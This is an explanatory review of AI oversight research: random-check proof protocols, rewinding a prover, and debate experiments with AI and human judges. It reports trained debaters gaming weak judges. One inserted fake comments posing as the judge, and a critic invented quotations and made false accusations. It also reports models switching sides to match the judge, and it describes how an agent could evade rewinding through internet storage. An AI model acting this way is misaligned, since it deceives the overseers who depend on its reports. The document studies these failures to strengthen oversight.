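Random checks work much better when a false conclusion requires many errors. *How to Avoid Debate*, published in July 2026, uses this fact to remove the need for a truthful debater.

Adi Shamir showed in 1992 that a single prover can convince a fast verifier that uses randomness of the answer to any problem in PSPACE, the same class of problems that debate can settle. But his method needs a full mathematical description of the computation, so it does not apply when the computation consults an oracle such as human judgement.

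The new protocols handle oracles when the computation is ε-robust, meaning that its output stays the same whenever at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers are wrong. In the dispute over 99 papers, each query asks whether one paper is correct and supports the claim. If 33 papers meet both conditions, Alice has to misreport at least 17 others to reach 50. The result therefore stays the same with up to 16 wrong answers, and ε is about 0.16. If 49 papers meet both conditions, a single wrong answer can change the result.

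Suppose Alice writes down an answer to every query, and the answers lead to a false output. More than a fraction ε of them must then be wrong. The verifier picks q answers at random and puts the same queries to the oracle. Each pick has less than a 1 − ε chance of landing on a correct answer, so the chance that she finds nothing wrong is at most

(1 − ε)^q ≤ e^(−εq).

With 1/ε picks, she has at least a 63% chance of exposing the lie, and with 3/ε at least 95%.

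| Fraction of answers that a lie must exceed, ε | Picks for a 95% chance of exposing it |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 9 |
| 0.1 | 29 |
| 0.01 | 299 |
| 0.001 | 2,995 |

The total number of answers doesn't appear in the formula. If ε is 0.1, 29 picks are enough whether Alice answered a thousand queries or a billion.

The verifier still needs to know that Alice fixed her answers before hearing which ones to reveal, and that the answers really lead to the output she claims. The most efficient protocol for robust computations deals with both problems:

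1. Alice runs the computation, records every query and answer, and sends the verifier a short digital fingerprint of the record.
2. She proves that she has a record that matches the fingerprint and leads to the claimed output. A method that Joe Kilian published in 1992 keeps this proof much shorter than the record.
3. The verifier asks for 2/ε random entries. Alice reveals them, and the verifier uses the fingerprint to confirm that she hasn't altered them.
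4. The verifier puts those queries to the oracle and rejects if any answer differs.

Alice could change her entries after hearing the verifier's choice if she could break the cryptography behind the fingerprint. The protocol therefore has computational soundness, which holds only against provers with limited computing power. Other versions have statistical soundness, which holds against any prover, but they require more work from the verifier as the computation grows.

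Annalisa Barbara, Alessandro Chiesa and Ziyi Guan proved that no single-prover protocol can do this efficiently for every computation that uses an oracle. Suppose the oracle's answers follow no pattern and the output depends on every one of them. Alice can then change the output with a single false answer, and the verifier has to check them all to be sure of finding it. The conference schedule has this problem, and so does *How to Avoid Debate*'s own example of a legal contract in which every passage has to be correct.

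The researchers suggest that redundancy, such as asking several people the same question and taking the majority answer, could make many tasks robust. This helps when the result depends on a single judgement. If 101 people all give the same answer, a liar has to misreport 51 of their answers to change the result. But redundancy doesn't make a chain of 1,000 necessary steps robust. With 101 answers per step, misreporting 51 of the 101,000 answers corrupts one step, so the verifier needs only about twice as many picks as she would with one answer per step. To be robust, the argument would need several separate routes to its conclusion.

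The verifier can also handle a fragile computation if the oracle's answers follow a simple pattern. If they follow a low-degree polynomial, the verifier needs only one query. Two different low-degree polynomials agree at very few points, so a false record almost always disagrees with the oracle at a random point. Any database can be extended to such a polynomial. But each new value depends on the entire database, so someone the verifier trusts would have to calculate it, and nobody has such a formula for human judgement.

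All these protocols assume that the verifier has a description of the computation and lacks only the time to run it. With advanced AI, the difficulty is often that nobody knows how to do the task, and this work leaves that case open.

### Rewinding the prover

The fingerprint is there to stop Alice from adapting her record to the verifier's questions. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, October 2026) shows how to do this without cryptography. The method relies on the prover being a program running on a machine the verifier controls. The verifier can save the program's state, ask a question, and then restore the saved state, so the program has no memory of the question.

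Suppose Alice has falsely reported that 66 papers support the claim, and the verifier asks for her running totals after paper 40 and after paper 41. If Alice hears both questions, she can invent one total and choose the other to fit, but if the verifier rewinds her to her saved state between questions, she must answer each without knowing about the other. That state already determines how she would answer any question, so her answers amount to a fixed table even if she never wrote one out.

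A single false entry in such a table would be easy to miss. The protocol therefore has Alice encode her record so that the encodings of any two different records differ in many places. The verifier can read a few random places to tell whether the encoding is close to that of a valid record. The verifier then compares a sample of the record's answers with the oracle, as before.

This method's soundness is statistical, so it holds even against a prover with unlimited computing power. The verifier makes a number of oracle queries proportional to 1/ε, and an honest prover's work grows only in proportion to the size of the computation. The verifier must read the description of the computation once, but can reuse that information for many inputs.

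Rewinding also makes retries less useful to a dishonest prover. In the proof systems that blockchains use, a dishonest prover can retry in private until a false proof happens to pass, so designers aim to make success take about 2¹²⁸ attempts. A rewindable prover gets only one attempt per run, and the verifier sees it, so Guan and colleagues consider an error rate of 2⁻⁴⁰ low enough. For one standard calculation, their prover was 1.8 to 2.1 times as fast as that of a leading system, partly because of this higher error rate and partly because it needed no cryptographic fingerprint.

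AI progress may be another reason to avoid cryptography. Guan and colleagues point to AI-discovered results from October 2026, still under review, that would, if correct, refute the exponential time hypothesis, a common assumption about how hard certain problems are. A further paper uses those results to derive a faster way to solve the problem behind elliptic-curve cryptography, which would also work only if they hold. Guan and colleagues question whether AI oversight should depend on such assumptions.

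The guarantee fails if the prover can store information anywhere that the verifier doesn't rewind. An AI agent with internet access could post the first question somewhere and read it after the rewind. The saved state must also include whatever produces the model's random choices. A customer who reaches a model through another company's service can't enforce either condition. Guan and colleagues also ignore the resources needed to save and restore the model, although the protocol has to copy a large model's state to restore it before every question.

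They tried the method on images of handwritten digits. The oracle was a small classifier that predicts the digit from only six pixels of an image, with 59.4% accuracy. The computation ran it on many random sets of six pixels from one image and output whether more than half of its predictions were, say, a 5. The number of sets ranged from 2⁸ (256) to 2²⁶ (about 67 million).

The verifier made about 76 queries at every size because typical values of ε stayed between 0.30 and 0.32. By the sampling formula, with ε at 0.31, it takes 77 picks to bring the chance of missing a lie below 2⁻⁴¹, the researchers' target for this step. At the largest size, checking took the verifier an eighth as long as running the computation would have, while the prover took about 60 times as long. The researchers had stored the classifier's answers in advance, which made the direct computation unusually fast.

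This demonstrates how much work the method takes in an easy case, since the researchers chose 50 images on which the majority was fairly clear. A verifier could also estimate a majority without a prover by drawing about 76 sets of pixels herself. A prover becomes useful when the computation does something more complicated with the answers, such as using them to decide what to ask next.

### What debate and single-prover proofs assume

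The table compares the single-prover protocols with doubly-efficient debate, in which Alice writes out her whole argument and Bob names one step he thinks is false.

| | Doubly-efficient debate | Proof with a fingerprint | Rewindable proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest AI systems needed | One of the two | None | None |
| How a false step comes to light | The opponent checks every step | Random sampling | Random sampling |
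| Works if one false step changes the answer | Yes | No | No |
| Steps the judge must check | One | About 1/ε | About 1/ε |
| Further requirement | The honest debater can do the work | The prover cannot break the cryptography | The verifier can restore the prover's entire memory |

An honest opponent is most valuable when the argument is fragile, because without one the judge has to check every step herself. But if Bob is as dishonest as Alice, he can let a false step pass, and the judge may never find out. A developer who can't rule out collusion between two models might therefore prefer to use one model, require a robust argument from it, and do more checking.

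Li and colleagues' debate protocol falls between the two. Its limit on block sensitivity also requires that a few errors not change the conclusion, but the protocol still needs Bob to notice when Alice's argument exceeds the limit.

None of these methods corrects a mistaken oracle, because the theorems treat the oracle's answers as true. Random mistakes also add up, as they do over repeated debates. If the oracle is a person who wrongly rejects 1% of true answers, an honest prover fails a check of 76 answers about 53% of the time.

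The verifier can allow for random mistakes by checking more answers and tolerating a few failures. If ε is 0.1, she could check 100 answers and accept if no more than five fail. An honest prover would pass more than 99.9% of the time, and a dishonest one less than 6%, provided the person recognises false answers. But if a prover can predict which false answers this person tends to approve, it can limit its false answers to those, and even checking every answer would not expose it.

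## Fallible judges: what experiments with debate have found

A debater who can predict a judge's mistakes can win without forging anything. Suppose the judge in the dispute over 99 papers can open any paper, but wrongly believes that a large survey must be representative. Alice can fill her list with large surveys that questioned the wrong people. The papers are genuine and Alice quotes them accurately, so every fact the judge checks is true, but the judge still counts papers that should not count. Researchers use the term "judge hacking" for winning by exploiting the judge's systematic errors instead of by being right.

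Repeated checks can make up for a judge's random errors, but not for errors that Alice can find and exploit. If she has 20 false arguments, each with an independent 10% chance of fooling the judge, there is an 88% chance that at least one will work. Training reinforces the arguments that win, so after trying many she learns which ones work. If the same trick works on other questions, she can reuse it without further effort, so she may need little effort to persuade the judge even when evidence is hard to forge.

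Bob can explain what is wrong with the surveys, but this helps only if he can talk the judge out of her mistake. He can also exploit her other mistakes. No theorem establishes how often real judges overcome these problems, so we need experiments to find out.

### Hidden texts and verified quotations

Debate has had its clearest successes when the debaters can read a text that the judge cannot. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used the same kind of task as Michael and colleagues, but with AI models instead of human debaters. Two copies of GPT-4 Turbo read a science-fiction story and argued for different answers to a question about it, in three rounds of at most 150 words each. Software marked the quotations that matched the story, and the researchers told the judge to trust only those.

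| Judge | Question alone | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

The figures show how often the judge chose the right one of two answers. An AI judge that could read the whole story was right 92.5% of the time.

The theory of hard evidence would predict these gains, since neither debater could invent a quotation that passed the check and each could supply what the other left out. But some of the gain comes from access to the text. Elasky and colleagues point out that debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can read the passage, which suggests that the debaters helped judges find evidence more than evaluate it.

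Khan and colleagues also tested how debaters' persuasiveness affects judges' accuracy. To make a debater stronger without training it, they had it write up to 16 versions of an argument and had another model pick the most persuasive. In a tournament among 20 debaters, models did better when they defended the right answer, and this advantage was larger for stronger debaters. Judges were therefore more accurate when strong debaters faced each other. In consultancy, the same selection helped consultants with wrong answers more than those with right ones, so judges became less accurate as consultants became more persuasive.

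The AI judges favoured longer arguments, and some changed their verdict when the researchers swapped the order of the debaters. They also gave verified quotations too little weight compared with unverified ones, which limits how useful verification can be. Khan and colleagues dealt with these problems by limiting length, judging each debate in both orders and rewriting the judge's instructions.

Also in 2024, Kenton and colleagues extended the comparison to nine tasks, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the debater and four models as judges. In three tasks, the debaters had an article that the judge could not see, though the judge could rely on verified quotations from it. In the other six, which included mathematics, logic and questions about images, the debaters and the judge had the same information.

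When an article was hidden from the judges, debate made all but the weakest more accurate than they were alone, though giving them the article helped more. Debate helped much less on the text-only tasks where nothing was hidden. GPT-3.5 gained a little, Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no clear gain, and both the weakest judge and Gemini 1.5 Pro did better without a debate. Gemini 1.5 Pro was judging copies of itself, so it had no stronger model to learn from.

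Debate was more useful for catching a model's own mistakes. When models could choose which answer to defend, judges usually believed a consultant that chose wrongly. They noticed a wrong choice much more often when a debater had to defend it against an opponent, though they also rejected somewhat more correct answers.

### When nothing is hidden from the judge

A debater can help a judge who already has all the information if it points out something she would have missed. Elasky and colleagues tested this in May 2026 on 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles. A proposer wrote a solution, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker judge decided whether it was correct. In the consultancy runs, the proposer defended its solution without a critic.

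The researchers scored judges by macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies incorrect ones, so a judge cannot score well by approving everything. The last two columns of the table come from a review of transcripts and show how often a judge that reached the right verdict had done some checking of its own.

| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from debate, in points | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
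|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 7.3 to 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The result for the larger Qwen pair is a range because the pair was tested with two versions of the judge's instructions. The differences for the last two pairs could easily be due to chance.

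According to Elasky and colleagues, the three pairs that gained met two conditions. The critic was better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge treated the critic's objections as claims to check. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge. Those judges also checked less when they had a critique to read, and summarised the critic's opinion as if it were testimony.

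Both conditions failed in the same two pairs, so the experiment cannot show which matters more. Both may also reflect the models' general capability. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a later summary that adds mathematics problems, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal say that debate helps when the judge is above a certain level of capability.

Debate helped mainly by leading the judge to reject more wrong solutions. In the pairs that improved, the share of wrong solutions the judge approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the judge rejected about as many correct ones as before. For training, this is more valuable than approving more correct solutions, because approving a wrong solution rewards the model for producing it. Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's first message. Removing the later rebuttals left 94% to 99% of verdicts unchanged.

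A developer could test for both conditions before relying on debate. But testing whether the critic is better than the judge requires questions with known answers, and the result might not carry over to questions without them. Each judge in the experiment also came from the same family of models as its debater. Models from the same family may miss the same errors, which a critic then couldn't point out.

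### Training against a judge

None of these experiments trained a model to win debates. Training is a harder test, because it searches for whatever the judge will reward.

In 2026 the research group Arcadia Alignment approximated training by selecting from many sampled outputs. For each of 28 questions, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions and 50 critiques of every solution, and a weaker model, the judge, scored the results. On programming problems, choosing the solution the judge rated highest raised the approval rate but lowered the share of solutions that were correct. Adding a critic reversed the drop in correctness. Choosing the most damaging critiques brought no measurable further benefit, though with so few questions the researchers could have missed a modest one. Unlike training, selection on one question at a time also can't find a trick that works on all of them.

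Tricks of that kind appeared in 2026, when Kenton and colleagues trained models similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash with Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The judge could solve about two thirds of the competition mathematics problems by itself. The models in training started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

In some runs Alice had no opponent, and the judge decided whether her solution was right. Her reward kept rising, but her accuracy peaked and then fell. She learned to insert comments written as if they came from the judge or Bob. These appeared in about 90% of her solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in almost all of them by 60%. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

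Alice did not learn these tricks when Bob criticised her solutions. The correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth stayed stable for much longer, and Alice's accuracy levelled off near its peak. On problems outside the training set, her accuracy peaked at 74.7% with debate and 72.6% without. Training her on the true answers raised the peak to 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap.

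A gain of two points is small, and Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their statistics overstate its certainty. The stability is more important, because a developer who doesn't have the answers cannot tell when accuracy has peaked and so cannot stop training at the right moment.

The experiment also suggests that a model needs relatively few examples to learn judge hacking. When the judge supplied the rewards, the model's reward was nearly as high on new problems as on the ones it had trained on. The gap was much larger when the rewards came from the true answers. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge's errors are much the same from one question to the next, whereas mathematical skills are more specific. A model that learns to fool the judge on some questions can therefore fool it on others.

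### Restraining the critic

Adding a critic also gives a second player the chance to hack the judge. In early runs without a length limit, Bob's critiques grew much longer and he won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long arguments. Kenton and colleagues report that Alice's accuracy also collapsed. They restored the balance by penalising critiques over a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. They now think judge hacking is probably the default result of debate training unless the designer restrains the players.

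The limit helps by removing something the judge wrongly rewards. But it may also leave Bob too little room to explain a subtle error, and the judge may then approve a wrong solution. A limit also addresses only a bias the designer has noticed. This one was easy to notice because Bob was winning nearly every debate, but a trick that worked in one debate out of ten would be harder to spot.

Other remedies did worse. When the researchers showed the judge two solutions and asked it to pick the better one, the model learned to hack the judge faster than before. Requiring Alice to write in short numbered steps lowered her peak accuracy, and she later hacked the judge more severely.

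Even within the length limits, Bob used bold type and capital letters and announced catastrophic flaws. One version of his instructions told him to confirm correct solutions and never mislead the judge. Under that version, he often conceded early in training, but by the end he rarely did and behaved just as he did when told to argue against Alice. This is a reason to doubt that a model trained to win would keep following an instruction to seek the truth, like the one in Chen and colleagues' collaborative format.

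Bob, the critic, has the job of attacking Alice's solution as hard as he can, because the developer keeps only her first answer and discards everything he writes. Kenton and colleagues do not count his lies as a failure unless they work so well that Alice earns no more for a correct solution than for a wrong one.

Bob lied more when the judge was weaker. In one set of runs, the researchers stopped the judge from reasoning before its verdict and limited its response to 50 words. Bob then routinely invented quotations from Alice's solution and falsely accused her of misreading the question. The judge had both texts, so each lie would have been easy to check, but it was easily swayed. Letting Alice reply brought her accuracy nearly back to the level she reached with the stronger judge. A reply made no difference with the stronger judge, which already did well enough without one.

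Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with those of another team, which trained Qwen3-30B debaters on an easier set of mathematics problems at about the same time. Solutions became more accurate there too, but the critics learned to win with spurious objections, and judge hacking got worse as training went on. Kenton and colleagues point out that the Qwen model could solve and judge most of the problems before training. They think this is why the team weakened it by restricting its reasoning. Their own model still had much room to improve at both solving problems and criticising solutions.

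That explanation is plausible, because a critic that mostly sees correct solutions gains little from learning to find real errors. But Kenton and colleagues' own critics also took over before the length limits were introduced, so the limits may explain as much of the difference as the choice of problems does.

### Human judges and juries

People may make different mistakes from AI judges. In October 2026, Carro and colleagues reported experiments with 507 people, who judged claims about ten scientific and technological developments that few of them knew well. About half the participants started with a false general belief about the topic. For example, someone who thinks supersonic airliners never flew is likely to give the wrong answer to a question about one crashing. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite answers in three turns of up to 100 words.

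Accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. In consultancy it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could be due to chance. Debate therefore corrected some false beliefs, but judges choosing between two answers were still wrong more than four times in ten. The human judges in Khan and colleagues' experiment reached 88%. Among other differences between the experiments, Khan and colleagues' judges had verified quotations, while these judges had only the debaters' word and their own knowledge.

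Judges who were more confident were more often right. Among people who judged a debate alone or before a group discussion, 61% were right overall. Among the 28% who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100, 75% were right. A developer could use only the confident verdicts as rewards, but this would mean discarding most of the verdicts.

AI judges gave mixed results. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% after it read debates, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that may be due to chance. The accuracy of Gemma 3 4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The researchers also instructed some judges to hold a true or false belief about the topic. When Claude Sonnet 4 started with a false belief, its accuracy was 13% before the debate and 8% after, so reading both sides did not correct the belief.

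Carro and colleagues then tested juries. In theory, a jury helps if its members make different mistakes. If three judges are each right 60% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right 65% of the time, and with seven judges this rises to 71%. If all the judges make the same mistakes, the vote is right 60% of the time however many there are. A jury should also be harder to hack if its members have different weaknesses, because a trick has to work on most of them to change the verdict.

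Majority votes formed from the human judges' verdicts were right 62.5% of the time after the debate, compared with 43.1% before it. Weighting the votes by confidence raised accuracy to 65.3% after the debate and 45.8% before it. These figures come from regrouping the verdicts of people in other conditions, so they show what voting could add but not how a real jury would behave. Discussing the debate in small groups did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% afterwards.

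For panels of AI judges, the variety of models mattered more than the number of judges. Panels of seven were not reliably better than panels of three. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49% to 44%. In panels of seven that mixed models from several developers, discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64%.

The researchers also measured how often judges in the minority changed their answers. In panels of seven identical models, 16.5% of those with the right answer gave it up, while only 8.6% of those with the wrong answer corrected it. In mixed panels, the figures were 11.1% and 27.8%. Identical judges seem to have followed the majority whether or not it was right. A developer building a jury would therefore do better to use different models and count their votes separately than to add more copies of one model. Nobody trained debaters against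 these juries, so the experiments do not show how long a mixed jury would remain reliable against a debater searching for weaknesses the judges share.

### Is the truth more persuasive?

Debate relies on the right answer being at least slightly easier to defend to the judge. In 2024, Khan and colleagues and Kenton and colleagues both found that debaters won more often when they defended the right answer. Khan and colleagues also reported that this advantage grew with the debaters' skill, but Kenton and colleagues found no clear sign of such growth on text-only tasks where the judge could see everything. The growth may therefore depend on the hidden texts and verified quotations that Khan and colleagues used.

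In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) tested whether models argue better for what they believe. They asked four models 145 subjective questions, many of them moral dilemmas, and counted an answer as a model's belief if the model gave it consistently. The models then debated the questions, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge. All four were more persuasive when they defended their own view. But another model, which compared individual arguments without knowing what the debaters believed, rated those that went against the debater's belief as clearer and more relevant.

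This is weak evidence about truth, because the questions have no agreed answers and the experiment measures the advantage of arguing for one's own view. The judge's own opinions may also explain much of the result. When the debaters spoke simultaneously, Haiku chose the same side of a question about 85% of the time, whoever was arguing for it. If models tend to share opinions, a debater defending its own view is often defending the judge's view as well. When the debaters took turns, the second speaker had an advantage unrelated to sincerity or truth in all but one of the pairings.

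In the same study, the models read a description of a judge who disagreed with them and then chose which side to defend. They often switched to the judge's side. Training that rewards winning would encourage this switching, which is especially dangerous in open debates, where the developer wants to rely on the debater's choice of answer.

Other results suggest that the truth can be hard to convey. Kenton and colleagues used the correct answers to reward Bob for convincing the judge of the right verdict, whether that meant attacking Alice's solution or supporting it, but he made slow progress. A version of Bob that only had to classify solutions as right or wrong learned reasonably well, so the difficulty seems to lie in persuading the judge. The judge may have been resistant to changing its verdict, or its votes may have been too noisy for Bob to learn from. Judges also overlooked many errors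 in Chen and colleagues' competitive debates, which is further evidence against the truth having a dependable advantage. Human judges can be manipulated too. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) found that rhetorical style moved 369 human judges by 8.6 percentage points towards the side using it.

The experiments suggest that the truth has a modest advantage, mostly where the judge can verify something or is capable enough to check an objection. They may overstate this advantage. Developers had trained most of these models to be honest, which Kenton and colleagues note may hamper the side arguing for a falsehood. Also, in most tests of deception, including the one with a deceptive prover described earlier, researchers instruct a model to lie but give it no chance to learn what fools the judge.

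Training can also override an instruction to deceive. When Kenton and colleagues told the model Alice to give wrong answers and then trained it as usual, it soon ignored the instruction and solved the problems, apparently because that was the easier way to win. The result is encouraging about the incentives in debate, but it provides little evidence about a model that has acquired a deceptive goal in some other way and pursues it persistently.

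Forged evidence from outside the debate has been tested even less. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, software exposed any invented quotation. In the mathematics and programming experiments, the question and the solution contained everything the judge needed. Carro and colleagues' debaters could make any claim about supersonic airliners, but they could not support it with a fabricated crash report or plant one in an archive for the judge to find. When judges in these experiments believed a fabrication, they could usually have exposed it by checking. None of the experiments tested how judges would do if the record they consulted was itself forged.
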